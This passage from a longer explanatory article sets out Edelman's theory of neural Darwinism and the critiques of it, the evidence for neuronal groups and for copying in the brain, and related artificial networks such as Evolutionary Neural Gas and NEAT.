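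Patton and Parisi were not convinced that variation between brains alone proves that genes leave the wiring open, because the animals might have different genes. They found better support in Changeux and Danchin's argument that the genome holds too little information to specify every connection.

They also noticed that Edelman tested his rejection of computation by writing computer programs. If a program can carry out the process, an algorithm can describe it. Edelman had argued that neurons no more compute an algorithm than lions and antelopes compute the equations that describe their numbers. Patton and Parisi answered that the electrical impulses in a computer don't compute an algorithm either, yet people still need algorithms to understand what the computer is doing. Edelman's objection is more defensible when narrowed to the claim that a brain can learn categories that nobody has supplied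 in advance.

### The three mechanisms

The theory's basic unit is the neuronal group, a set of hundreds to thousands of neighbouring neurons strongly connected to one another. Three mechanisms act on these groups.

Developmental selection produces the groups. Genes set the general plan of a brain region, but cells divide, move, stick together, die and extend or withdraw their axons slightly differently in every embryo. This variation produces a primary repertoire, a large collection of groups in each region that differ in their wiring. Much of Edelman's research was on cell adhesion molecules, surface proteins that hold cells together and influence where they go.

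Neuron death is only one item on that list. In a 2005 interview, *The theory of neural Darwinism*, Edelman mentioned it in passing along with cell division, movement and adhesion. In 1993 he described it as occurring at random within particular populations of neurons. Random deaths make brains differ, but the other processes would supply plenty of variation even if all the surplus neurons survived. In his 1987 book, he gave death a more selective role, citing evidence that neurons survive when they form suitable connections, but the theory doesn't depend on whether the deaths are random or selective.

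Experiential selection begins once most of the anatomy is in place. As the animal behaves, some populations of synapses strengthen and others weaken, and neuronal groups that contributed to successful behaviour become more likely to respond next time. These favoured groups make up the secondary repertoire. A group can grow by capturing neurons from neighbouring groups, which may shrink or disappear, but the neurons themselves survive. Edelman describes this as differential amplification rather than differential reproduction, which is why critics have asked whether it should be called Darwinian.

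Edelman proposed that reentry, a continual two-way exchange of signals between brain areas along many parallel connections, coordinates the groups. This would explain how a person sees a single red ball rolling past, even though different areas of the visual cortex respond mainly to colour, shape or movement and no master area seems to combine them. When a firecracker goes off, the flash and the bang activate groups in different maps at about the same time. The connections between those groups get stronger, so later activity in one map tends to activate the other. Edelman called two maps joined in this way a classification couple. He distinguished reentry from feedback, in which a signal corrects an error, as in a thermostat. Reentry has no preset target and can produce responses that neither map would produce alone.

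Selection from a repertoire works only if the repertoire probably contains something useful. Suppose a randomly wired group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding well to a given object. A repertoire of 1,000 groups then has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. A repertoire of 10,000 is almost certain to contain one, and will probably contain about ten, all wired differently. Edelman called this degeneracy, meaning that different structures can do the same job. In *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, Edelman and Reeke contrast it with redundancy, which means having identical copies. A bicycle and a bus are degenerate ways of getting to work, whereas a second identical bicycle would be redundant. Degenerate parts are less likely than identical copies to fail together, and one of them may suit a new situation better.

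Selection also needs a criterion of success. Edelman called the built-in criteria "values" and thought that evolution had supplied them. An infant's preference for warmth and food is an example. Values determine whether the animal's recent behaviour counts as a success, but not how the animal can get what it wants.

### The simulated touch cortex

In the early 1980s Michael Merzenich and colleagues found that the map of the hand in an adult monkey's somatosensory cortex, the region that responds to touch, can change. After they cut a nerve or repeatedly stimulated the same patch of skin, the borders between parts of the map moved. Pearson, Finkel and Edelman (1987), in *Plasticity in the organization of adult cerebral cortical maps*, built a computer model to test whether competition between neuronal groups could explain this.

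At the start, each simulated neuron responded to a wide area of skin, although the neurons were already in roughly the right order. The simulation had to sharpen this blurred map and adjust it when the pattern of touch changed. Under the learning rule Edelman proposed for the receiving side of a synapse, the synapse changes strength when its activity closely coincides with activity at other synapses on the same cell. Touching one patch of skin activates many inputs together, so neighboring neurons can come to prefer the same patch. In the simulation, neurons formed groups that each responded to a small area of skin. The groups competed, and the borders between them stayed sharp but could move.

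The sharp borders mattered to Edelman because those in real monkeys are only one or two cells wide, even though the incoming axons spread much further. He argued that experience should produce sharp borders if it selects whole groups of neurons, whereas selecting neurons one at a time should leave the cells on either side mixed together.

A simpler model can produce much of the same behaviour without forming groups. *Modeling the Somatotopic Map* describes 900 units that receive input from 1,200 touch receptors scattered over a model hand. At each touch, the unit that responds most strongly and its neighbours shift their connections towards the spot touched. If a unit's preferred spot is 10 millimetres away and the learning rate is 0.1, the preferred spot moves 1 millimetre closer. The connections were random at first, but after 20,000 touches the units had formed an orderly map of the hand.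 The modellers then stopped touching the middle finger. After another 50,000 touches, the neighbouring fingers had taken over nearly all of its territory, much as they do in monkeys that have lost a finger.

Each unit in the simpler model might stand for a whole group, so this is not evidence against groups. But map reorganisation is poor evidence for them, because more than one mechanism can produce it. *Neural Network Simulation of Somatosensory Representational Plasticity* likewise concludes that the circuits responsible cannot be identified from only the amount of cortex devoted to a patch of skin and the size of each neuron's receptive field. *A Neural Field Model of the Somatosensory Cortex* locates more of the change in the connections from the thalamus, which it says the 1987 simulation underplayed.

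### Darwin III, from eye to category

The Darwin automata were attempts to show that selection could produce behaviour. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes the early ones. Darwin I was an abstract model of pattern recognition and degeneracy. Darwin II had recognition units more like neurons and learned to sort printed letters, but it could not act on anything. Darwin III had a simulated body that stayed in one place, with a movable eye and a four-jointed arm. The arm had a sense of touch at its tip and sensors for the angle of each joint.

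The automaton's task was to follow objects that appeared and moved at random, reach for them and sort them into kinds. Edelman and his colleagues specified its anatomy and values but not its behaviour. One value amounted to "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever an object strongly stimulated the centre of the eye, recently active synapses got stronger. Eye movements that happened to bring an object into the centre therefore became more likely, and the automaton learned to track. Reaching developed in a similar way. The arm first moved in all directions, and the movements that brought it close to an object gradually became dominant.

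Edelman and Reeke's patent covers an automaton with the same design and explains the learning rule. The change in a synapse depends on the activity of the sending cell, the activity of the receiving cell and a separate signal from the value system. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers:

change = 0.1 × value × (sending activity − 0.3) × (receiving activity − 0.3)

| Sending activity | Receiving activity | Value | Change in strength |
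|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | +0.030 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.004 |

A synapse strengthens most when both cells are active and a value signal indicates that the behaviour has just succeeded. Without the value signal, the same activity doesn't change the synapse. The synapse weakens if only one cell is active and strengthens slightly if both are quiet, as in Stollberg's model of muscle. The value signal goes to a large population of synapses at once and contains no information about the errors of individual synapses.

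Darwin III combined vision with touch to categorise objects. One set of neuronal groups responded to the object's visual pattern. Another set responded to the changing angles of the arm's joints as it traced the object's outline, which differ between a smooth edge and a bumpy one. Reentrant connections linked the two sets, so certain combinations of appearance and feel came to activate them together. The output was a flailing movement of the arm. Edelman's team presented 55 objects eight times each, and Darwin III separated those that were both striped and bumpy from those that were smooth or had no stripes.

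Without the value networks, the automaton's behaviour did not settle into any useful pattern. No two copies behaved identically, though they tended to converge on similar skills. These results show that a general learning rule and a few built-in values can produce categories without a program that lists them. They provide weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Removing the values shows that the automaton needs a signal of success, as do many non-selectional learning systems. A better test of the selectional claim would be to give all the groups the same initial wiring and see how much worse the automaton does.

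Edelman also acknowledged that, because the same people had designed the automaton and its world, they might have made the task easier without meaning to. His group therefore connected the next simulation, Darwin IV, to a wheeled machine that collected coloured blocks in a real room.

### Darwin VII and Darwin X

*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes two later robots with larger simulated brains. Darwin VII had a camera, two microphones and a gripper. A group of computers controlled it by radio, simulating about 20,000 neuronal units with 450,000 connections.

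The robot drove among metal blocks marked with stripes or blobs. Its gripper "tasted" each block by measuring how well the block conducted electricity. Striped blocks conducted well, which Edelman's group had defined as a good taste, and blocks with blobs conducted badly. Darwin VII had innate responses to taste but not to the patterns, so its task was to learn which pattern went with which taste.

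The learning rule again relied on values. Gripping a block activated the value system, and connection strengths changed with Darwin VII's experience until, after about ten encounters, the sight of a block's pattern was enough to activate the good or bad response. The robot then gripped striped blocks and backed away from blocks with blobs more than 90% of the time. It could also relearn after the experimenters switched the tastes. Two copies with different histories would develop different patterns of activity for the same kind of block, much as Changeux and his colleagues had expected different wirings to support the same behaviour.

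Many kinds of network can learn to link a sight to a taste, which is simple conditioning. Darwin X provides more distinctive evidence. It had 90,000 units, 1.4 million connections and a model of the hippocampus, and it had to find a platform on the floor that its camera could not see, using coloured strips on the walls as landmarks. After 8–10 runs it went straight there from any starting point. The researchers could record every unit, so they picked one that sent signals to the motor system and traced back everything that had made it fire. They found that very many different paths could lead to the same result. This directly demonstrates degeneracy in an artificial brain, but Edelman offered it only as a suggestion about living brains.

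His group also built a soccer-playing robot that combined a simulated brain with ordinary programmed reflexes. In 2005 it won all five games against a conventionally programmed robot from Carnegie Mellon University. Edelman gave most of the credit to its ability to learn, but the two robots also differed in other ways, so the results don't show how much learning contributed.

### Do neuronal groups exist?

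Edelman wrote that some of his predictions were so fundamental that the theory should be discarded if they failed. The central one was that neuronal groups exist and are the units of selection in the brain.

Part of his case was theoretical. Cortical neurons have so many connections to their neighbours that it is hard to imagine one acting alone. Groups would also make the brain more reliable, since a group can keep working after losing a few neurons. Reentry could hardly run from one neuron to another, because their branches spread so widely and overlap so much.

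The claim was vaguer than it sounded. In one passage of the 1987 book, Edelman defined a cortical group as neurons that all have the same receptive field, the part of the skin or visual scene they respond to. The vision scientist Horace Barlow objected that there was no evidence for this in the visual cortex. When Patton or Parisi asked Edelman about this, he said he had meant similar fields. But neighbouring neurons have similar fields in any smooth map, whether or not it consists of groups. Barlow also asked how an animal would benefit if a group recruited more cells to do the job it already did. Patton and Parisi shared his doubt.

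Edelman's anatomical evidence was that parts of the cortex visibly divide into patches, such as ocular dominance columns and the barrels in the touch cortex of rodents, each of which serves one whisker. His most direct evidence came from Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, who showed cats a moving bar in 1989. While the bar was visible, single neurons in the visual cortex fired in time with the electrical activity of the tissue around them, at about 40 cycles per second. Other experiments found synchrony between separate visual areas and, in 1991, between the two halves of the brain. Cutting the fibres that join the two halves abolished the synchrony between them. Edelman took the local synchrony as evidence of groups and the distant synchrony as evidence of reentry. His team's simulations had produced similar synchrony, which disappeared when the team disrupted the reentrant connections.

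The fibre-cutting experiment is good evidence that distant neurons need connections to synchronise. The evidence for groups is weaker, because neighbouring neurons might fire together only because they share an input. Even if they do form a strongly connected group, experience might select something other than the group.

Later experiments weakened the idea that synchrony binds the parts of an object together. In 1998 Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse showed monkeys a textured figure on a background and found that neurons responding to the same region were no more synchronous than neurons responding to different regions. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the frequency of rhythms near 40 Hz depends on contrast, so the light and dark parts of a single object could produce different rhythms. These rhythms may still have a function, though a different one from the one Edelman proposed.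 In 2001 Pascal Fries and colleagues reported that neurons responding to something a monkey was attending to became more synchronous.

The argument from sharp borders has also become less secure. In 2005 Kenichi Ohki, Clay Reid and colleagues recorded the activity of hundreds of neighbouring neurons at once. In cats, neurons that preferred lines at the same angle lay together, with very precise borders. In rats, neurons with different preferences were mixed together, the salt-and-pepper pattern that Edelman had expected if single neurons were the units. Rats see well without this kind of grouping, although their neurons might form groups on some other basis. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) questions the evidence that the maps change. It re-examines many of the classic studies of people and animals and argues that the apparent takeover of cortex comes partly from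 how researchers draw the maps.

Columns are also less persuasive evidence than they once seemed. Daniel Adams and Jonathan Horton found in 2003 that some squirrel monkeys have clear ocular dominance columns and others have almost none. In *Cortical Maps*, Swindale and Goodhill (2022) still list whether cortical maps have any function as an open question. If they don't, a patchy map is weak evidence about the units the brain works with.

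Strongly connected groups do exist in some form. In 2011 Rodrigo Perin, Thomas Berger and Henry Markram tested connections between pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex and found that the cells clustered into groups. Each group had only a few dozen members, typically more than a tenth of a millimetre apart, so several groups could share the same space. The arrangement was similar across animals, and Perin and his colleagues thought it did not depend on experience. Edelman had proposed much larger groups of neighbouring cells, which experience would reshape.

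A few researchers still interpret cortical maps in Edelman's terms. Takahashi, Yokota and Kanzaki (2013), in *Response Variance in Functional Maps*, found that larger areas of the rat auditory cortex contain neurons with more varied responses, and that training alters this variety. They suggest that a larger area provides more variants for selection. A larger area might also contain more kinds of neuron for reasons unrelated to selection.

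None of this shows that selection acts on groups. To test that, researchers could identify groups before an animal learns something and then see whether each group gains or loses influence as a whole. Wang and colleagues similarly measured TrkC before the sensory neurons began to die. If neurons changed independently of their group, that would count against Edelman. But he also allowed neurons to switch groups and the groups' borders to shift as the animal learns. Unless the theory limits how much a group can change while remaining the same group, almost any result could be made to fit it.

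## Is selection in the brain Darwinian?

Francis Crick, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA before he turned to neuroscience, doubted that experience selects neuronal groups at all. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he told an audience in San Diego that Edelman's book had "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas", but warned them not to conclude that all of it must be good. Oliver Sacks recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that Crick used to call the theory "neural Edelmanism".

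### Crick and Michod

In his 1989 review of Edelman's book *Neural Darwinism*, Crick accepted that experience selects synapses, because a synapse that gets stronger is like a type of immune cell that becomes more numerous. But he thought this was true of almost every theory of neural networks. The new part of Edelman's theory was that experience selects groups of neurons, and Crick could find no such selection. In the simulated touch cortex, the connections start as a confused mass, and distinct groups appear only later. Experience cannot choose between groups that do not exist yet, so Crick suggested calling the process "group formation".

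The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod read the same book and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought the analogy between Edelman's theory and natural selection was close enough, even though groups of neurons don't reproduce. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) quote his analogy in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*. In natural selection, differences between organisms affect how many offspring they have, which changes how common each genotype is. In Edelman's theory, differences in wiring affect how well each group responds to a stimulus, which changes how likely the group is to respond next time. The probability of responding takes the place of reproductive success.

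Edelman agreed with Michod. In 1993 he replied that his critics had misunderstood selection. He argued that the brain keeps generating variation and selects at several levels, so "neural Darwinism" was a reasonable metaphor. This is a fairly modest defence, since the metaphor can be apt even if selection in the brain works differently from natural selection.

Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, distinguishes selection from construction, which gives a better answer to Crick's complaint that selection of synapses is trivial. The brain constructs a connection when activity makes a new synapse grow where one is needed, and it selects when activity determines which of several existing synapses remain. The theory that the brain selects its synapses is therefore not trivial, because it would be false if the brain constructed them instead. The distinction does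 not answer Crick's other objection to Edelman, that the groups form during the process that is supposed to select them.

Garson cares about the distinction because of a philosophical theory on which a trait's function is the effect it was selected for. A bee's sting, for example, has the function of protecting the colony because stings did that in the past and so helped bees with stings leave more descendants. The theory has trouble explaining how the brain area people use for reading could have that function, because writing is too recent for evolution to have selected such an area. If experience selects synapses within a lifetime, those synapses can acquire new functions. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of the theory rules this out, because it requires something like copying. Garson drops that requirement and also counts traits that a biological population merely retains at the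 expense of others. Oddly, the brain changes behind a drug addiction might then have a function by the standards of neural selection but be a malfunction by those of evolution.

### Growth or selection

Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle criticized neural Darwinism in a 1996 article called "Is neural development Darwinian?" According to Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues, the article was directed at an idea that Wilhelm Roux put forward in 1888, that growing nerve branches, and perhaps whole neurons, struggle with one another for space and nourishment. Purves and his colleagues thought that development consisted mainly of growth.

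Purves had evidence for this from the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. Its incoming axons end in small balls of synapses called glomeruli. In 1989 Anthony-Samuel LaMantia and Purves looked at the same glomeruli repeatedly in living mice as the animals grew. New glomeruli appeared among the old ones, which stayed. If the mice had first made too many glomeruli and then discarded some, a few should have disappeared.

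Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development*, argued that activity guides the growth of axons and dendrites, so that a brain builds the circuits it needs without having to find them in a surplus. In a commentary on their paper, *Neural construction*, Purves (1997) wrote that circuits develop gradually under the "instructive influence of neural activity", whereas Edelman had rejected instruction.

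One reply is that parts of the brain clearly have a surplus. In 1993 Jean-Pierre Bourgeois and Pasko Rakic counted synapses in the visual cortex of macaques at different ages. The density rose steeply around birth, stayed high for a long time and fell around puberty. Another reply is that growth and selection can alternate. Cziko, in *Brain Evolution and Development*, quotes Changeux's observation that synapses in the human cortex proliferate "in successive waves from birth to puberty". If activity selects from each wave, the brain will become more orderly as it grows, and the environment will seem to be instructing it.

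Counting synapses cannot distinguish selection from construction, so researchers have to follow individual synapses or dendritic spines over time. Anthony Holtmaat, Karel Svoboda and colleagues did this in the touch cortex of adult mice in 2006. Most new spines disappeared within a week. When the researchers trimmed alternate whiskers to change what the mice could feel, more of the new spines lasted on some kinds of neuron. This looks like selection from a steady supply of candidates. But the glomeruli look like construction, and different parts of the brain need not develop in the same way.

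### The Price equation

Fernando and colleagues argue that Crick and Michod were using two different meanings of "selection". Michod's meaning fits an equation that George Price published in 1970, which covers both subset selection and Darwinian selection. Suppose each member of a population has a trait *z* and an amplification *w*, which is how much its weight in the population grows or shrinks. The equation is

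average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × change in *z*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to gain more weight. The last term covers changes in the members themselves.

For example, suppose three neuronal groups start with equal weight and respond to some object with different strengths.

| Response *z* | Share before | Amplification *w* | Share after |
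|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

The average response is 0.5 and the average amplification is 1. To find the covariance, we multiply each group's distance from the average amplification by its distance from the average response, then average the three products. This gives (0.15 + 0 + 0.15)/3 = 0.1. No group has changed its own response, so the last term is zero. The average response therefore rises by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

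Michod was right that this is selection in Price's sense, even though nothing has reproduced. But repeating the same amplification raises the average response to 0.67, then 0.72, and after ten rounds to just under 0.8, as the best group becomes dominant. The average can never exceed 0.8, because no group responds more strongly than that and amplification doesn't strengthen any group's response.

A response better than any group already gives can appear only if something changes the groups. Suppose learning also raises every group's response by 0.05 during the first round. The last term of the equation is then 0.05, and this improvement, which does not come from selection between groups, brings the average to 0.65 and the best group's response to 0.85.

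Fernando and colleagues use this to restate Crick's objection to the simulated touch cortex. If groups change drastically while experience is supposedly selecting between them, the last term accounts for most of the improvement. They concede the problem, but suggest that selection between groups could become important once the groups have settled. Running the simulation and calculating both terms would test this, but nobody had done so when they wrote.

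Even a large covariance would not show much about whether selection in the brain is Darwinian, because Price meant his equation to be extremely general. He told a friend that it described choosing a radio station by turning a dial as well as it described evolution. John Maynard Smith said he did not understand it, because it is a statistical summary and he preferred models with a mechanism. The equation covers one step at a time and is not enough on its own to predict the covariance in the next step.

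Ordinary reasoning about evidence can also fit this standard. Suppose a detective thinks three suspects are equally likely to be guilty, then finds a clue that would turn up with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on who did it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, changes the suspects' chances of guilt from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the same numbers as in the table. Fernando and colleagues point out that the theorem has the same form as a standard equation for how the shares of different types change in an evolving population. A brain that updated its beliefs perfectly would therefore look selectional by this standard, whatever its neurons were doing.

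### Units of evolution

Crick's use of "selection" was closer to the other meaning, which applies to organisms and genes. Maynard Smith called anything that meets his three conditions (multiplication, heredity and variation) a unit of evolution. A mule is not one because it cannot multiply. A fire can multiply, but it has no traits of its own to pass on, since a fire started by a match burns no differently from one started by lightning.

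Mature neurons, like mules, do not reproduce, so they are not units of evolution. A neuronal group that takes neurons from its neighbours grows, but it does not produce a second group with the same wiring. Fernando and colleagues conclude that neuronal groups are not units of evolution either, so Edelman's theory is not Darwinian in this sense.

Synapses are a more difficult case. Paul Adams proposed in 1998 that a synapse replicates when it gets stronger and dies when it gets weaker. In his view, a synapse that goes from releasing one packet of transmitter to releasing two has copied itself. Fernando and colleagues object that the two copies stay together, whereas a parent and its offspring normally separate and can have different fates. Adams also described an axon forming an extra synapse on a neighbouring cell, which he treated as a mutation. This is much more like Darwinian selection,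 because the new synapse has the same sending cell as the old one but a different receiving cell, and it can survive if the old one disappears.

The winning axon on a muscle fibre does something similar when its contacts spread across the endplate, although these contacts all join the same two cells. If synapses in the adult cortex regularly give rise to slightly different ones, and activity determines which last, cortical synapses could meet all three conditions. But a new synapse might form independently of the ones already there. Inheritance would require an existing synapse to make similar ones more likely to form.

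### What copying adds

Copying helps because it lets a population try out changes without losing what it already has. Suppose the brain could replace the group that responds at 0.2 with a slightly inaccurate copy of the group that responds at 0.8. The copy might respond at 0.7, but the brain would still have the original. It might instead respond at 0.9, and later copies could be made from it.

Van Belle objected in 1997 that a brain that cannot copy its best group of neurons risks ruining that group by experimenting on it. Using a modified version of Edelman's Darwin I simulation, he concluded that neural Darwinism amounts to random search, because a group that changes for the worse cannot go back. Fernando and colleagues think his conclusion is too strong, because several kinds of network improve through random changes guided by reward without storing their earlier states.

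They compare the possible methods to robots looking for the highest point in a range of mountains. If each robot keeps walking uphill, many will get stuck on small hills. The search goes better if the robots on higher ground take more of the steps, but the others are still stranded. If the higher robots can call the others over, the whole team can search the most promising area. They argue that Edelman's theory and selective stabilization include the competition for steps but nothing equivalent to calling the others over.

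To measure the difference, they searched for a network that could steer a camera-equipped robot towards a white triangle while ignoring a white rectangle, under lighting that varied widely. They ran the search in simulation and scored each network from 0 to 1. Random networks averaged about 0.02. Each method was limited to 8 million tests.

| Search method | Average final score | Best final score |
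|---|---|---|
| One network at a time, with random restarts | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Population with competition but no copying | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| The same population with copying | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two methods differed only in whether better networks could copy themselves into other places in the population. The search found a perfect network in all 85 runs with copying, but no run without it got much above half the maximum score.

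However, this problem should favour copying, because good solutions were rare and far apart and the scores were noisy. On smoother problems, simple uphill searches can do just as well. In 1994 Melanie Mitchell, John Holland and Stephanie Forrest found that one such search beat an evolutionary search on a problem they had designed to suit evolution. Fernando and colleagues also say they do not believe that real neural networks develop the way their robot controllers did. Their experiment shows why copying would be useful to a brain, but its usefulness is weak evidence that brains do it.

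### Could a brain copy its patterns?

Changeux's later work comes close to proposing Darwinian selection in the brain. He suggested that the adult brain spontaneously produces many short-lived activity patterns, which he called pre-representations, and stores the few that match sensory input. New patterns would arise when groups of neurons recombined, which would keep supplying variation long after development has ended. But Fernando and colleagues point out that Changeux gave no mechanism for a group to pass on whatever made it useful when it recombined with another.

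The neurobiologist William Calvin wrote in *Islands in the Mind* (1991) that survival of the fittest is not enough and that "Darwinism is all about the copying success of patterns". His proposal relied on pyramidal cells in the upper cortex, whose axons tend to skip their nearest neighbours and branch about half a millimetre away. Two cells that far apart could start firing in step, then recruit a third at the same distance from both. Repeating this would spread a triangular grid of synchronised cells across the cortex. Several overlapping grids would form a pattern that repeats in hexagons, and different patterns could compete for territory. Fernando and colleagues found no evidence for the ring of excitation that each cell would need to produce, and no working model of the whole process.

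Fernando, Szathmáry and others have proposed that the brain contains true units of evolution, an idea they call the neuronal replicator hypothesis. In one version, neurons copy patterns of activity without needing new connections. Each neuron in a row stays on (1) or off (0) until something changes it, and parallel connections link each one to a partner in a second row. When inhibition lifts briefly, the second row takes on the pattern of the first, so 10110 is copied as 10110, or as 10010 if there is an error.

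An earlier version, from 2008, copies the wiring itself and relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule observed in many real synapses. In its usual form, a synapse gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weaker if it fires just after.

Suppose three neurons form a chain in which A1 excites A2, and A2 excites A3. Each also excites a partner in a second layer, B1, B2 and B3, and these three begin with only weak connections to one another. When something stimulates A1, the A neurons fire in sequence, and their partners fire in the same order. B1 keeps firing just before B2, and B2 just before B3, so the connections from B1 to B2 and from B2 to B3 strengthen. As a result, the second layer develops the same chain of connections as the first.

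However, B1 also fires shortly before B3, so the rule may strengthen a connection from B1 to B3 that has no counterpart in the original. The 2008 model needed extra neurons to detect and correct such mistakes. A later version avoided them by letting a B neuron fire only when it received signals from its own layer and its A partner at the same time.

With a copying mechanism, the modellers could evolve networks of 20–30 neurons towards a wiring pattern they had chosen. The network closest to that pattern was copied into other places, and copying errors supplied the variation. In a real brain, something other than the modellers would have to determine which network was best.

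Size is another obstacle, because a mechanism that copies a small circuit reliably might fail badly on a whole neuronal group. A network of 20 neurons has 380 possible one-way connections, but one of 1,000 neurons, within the range Edelman gave for his groups, has 999,000. The number of possible routes for activity also grows quickly, so more wirings could produce the same timing.

### Evidence for copying

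The best candidate for copying in a living brain comes from cats with damaged retinas. In 2007 Joshua Young and colleagues studied neurons in the visual cortex that had lost their usual input from the eye. These neurons began responding to parts of the scene that other cortical neurons already responded to. According to a computer model, a timing rule like the one above could explain the pattern. Fernando and colleagues count this as a minimal case of copying, because one neuron takes on another's response. But this case involves single cells after an injury, not whole circuits in a healthy brain.

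Two other studies they cite are less direct. In 2010 Hope Johnson, Anubhuthi Goel and Dean Buonomano stimulated cultured slices of rat cortex with pulses at fixed intervals, and the tissue's later activity reflected the interval used. In 2009 John Isaac and colleagues took firing patterns recorded from rats' hippocampal neurons as the animals moved around, and found that replaying them in hippocampal slices could strengthen synapses. Both results show that patterned activity can leave a matching trace in neural tissue. But the patterns came from the experimenters' electrodes, so neither study shows one circuit copying another.

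Later work has mostly produced more models. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* simulates a population of networks that each store several activity patterns. The better outputs become inputs for other networks, which can learn them, so a good pattern changes slightly as it spreads. In 2021 Dániel Czégel, Szathmáry and colleagues described another model, in which networks learn to imitate one another's signals. These simulations make copying between circuits more plausible, but real brains may not use it.

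Fernando and colleagues suggested testing the hypothesis in slices and cultures, to find out how accurately one circuit can copy another and how large a circuit can be copied. A convincing experiment would give one piece of tissue an unusual pattern of connections, check whether a second piece acquires it, and then show that a third piece can acquire it from the second after the first has been disconnected. Otherwise, the second circuit might be only an imprint that cannot itself be copied.

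## Artificial networks that grow, compete and lose units

Researchers who study living neurons must infer the rules of competition from counts of survivors. In an artificial network, programmers write the rules, so the four questions have definite answers. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether competition improves the network.

### Units that reproduce

Evolutionary Neural Gas treats its units like animals in a crowded habitat. Licata and Lella (2007), in *Evolutionary Neural Gas (ENG)*, designed it to sort inputs into categories. Each unit has a position in the same space as the inputs, so if the inputs are dots on a page, every unit is also a point on that page. Training repeats these steps:

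1. For each input, find the closest unit, called the winner.
2. Move the winner 5% of the way towards the input, and move the units linked to it much less.
3. Let each unit meet the nearest winner, with a probability equal to how full the network is.
4. If they meet, link them. They then either produce two new units or, if the network is short of room, the program removes the weakest unit in the whole network. The weakest unit is the one that has stayed furthest from any input.
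5. If a unit meets no winner, it may produce one new unit with its closest neighbour.

The chance of reproducing falls as the network fills up, which limits its size. Let *x* be the number of units divided by the maximum allowed. In each round, births average 2*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)² = 1 − *x*² per unit and deaths average *x*². Births equal deaths when *x*² = 1/2, or about 71% full. Licata and Lella give 72%, which would be 86 of the 120 units allowed in their simulations.

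Each new unit lies between its parents. For example, parents at 0 and 8 produce either two units at 2 and 6 or a single unit at 4. The units therefore multiply, inherit and vary, as Darwinian selection requires, but reproduction never places a unit outside its parents' range. Units can explore beyond that range only in the second step, when they move towards inputs.

Licata and Lella compared their network with Growing Neural Gas, an older design that adds units on a fixed schedule. With inputs spread around a ring, the average path between two units was 3.61 links in their network and 6.4 in Growing Neural Gas. Path length describes a network's shape, not how well it sorts inputs. Some units in their network ended up where there were no inputs. Competition limited the network's size, but the experiment did not show that competition improved the categories.

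In *Unsupervised learning architecture based on neural Darwinism and Hopfield networks recognizes symbols*, Stepanik (2023) tried to build Edelman's neuronal groups out of individual units. He thought earlier models, including Edelman's own automata, had not done this. Each group was a Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other with the same weight in both directions. The units switch on or off one at a time, depending on their total input, until the group reaches one of its stable states, where no unit changes.

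Stepanik drew the 26 letters of the alphabet on a grid of 4 × 4 squares and created 49,961 groups of 16 units, one unit per square. The weights were random, except that connected groups started out similar. The program then worked as follows:

1. Set every group to the pattern of one letter.
2. Count how many units change before each group settles. A group that changes little already comes close to storing the letter, so it becomes highly excited.
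3. Add a fraction of the most excited groups' weights to those of the groups connected to them.
4. Pass weights in the same way to a second layer of 250 groups, which never receive the letters directly.

At the start, two of the 26 letters happened to be stable states of at least one group in the second layer, and after 10,000 presentations, 24 were.

In this model, successful groups copy their weights into others, and critics had found such copying missing from Edelman's theory. The model may also have produced new stable states. Four of the letters, about 15%, were not stable in any first-layer group at the beginning, but only two were missing from the second layer at the end. Mixing weights from several groups probably made the others stable.

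The network was an extremely wasteful way to recognise letters, using almost 800,000 units for 26 tiny patterns. Stepanik acknowledged that it could not cope with rotated or distorted letters. It also lost flexibility as it learned, because common patterns overwrote rare ones and no mutation supplied replacements.

Darrell Whitley thinks Edelman was wrong to rely on groups, because selection between groups is rare and unstable in nature. In an abstract in *EVO 2019 Late Breaking Abstracts* (edited by Mora and Esparcia-Alcázar, 2019), he describes using pure subset selection, generating neurons at random and searching for a combination that works well together.

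### Whole networks that reproduce

In neuroevolution, the competitors are usually entire networks. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published the best-known method, NEAT, in 2002. It evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights:

1. Start with a population of tiny networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs.
2. Test every network on the task and score it.
3. Discard the worst and let the better ones reproduce with random changes. A change can alter a weight, add a connection or insert a unit into an existing connection.
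4. Number each new connection when it first appears, so that the program can match up the corresponding parts of two parents.
5. Group networks with similar wiring into species, and make them compete mainly within their own species.

The last step protects networks with new units, which often do worse at first because their weights suit the old wiring. If they had to compete with the whole population immediately, they would probably disappear before evolution could adjust those weights.

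Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on balancing two poles on a moving cart. In the harder version, where the network could not sense how fast anything was moving, NEAT needed about 33,000 trials on average, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier method they cited. In an easier version, they removed parts of NEAT to see which ones mattered. The full method needed 3,600 trials and always succeeded. Without species, which partly shelter new designs from competition, it needed 25,600 and failed a quarter of the time.

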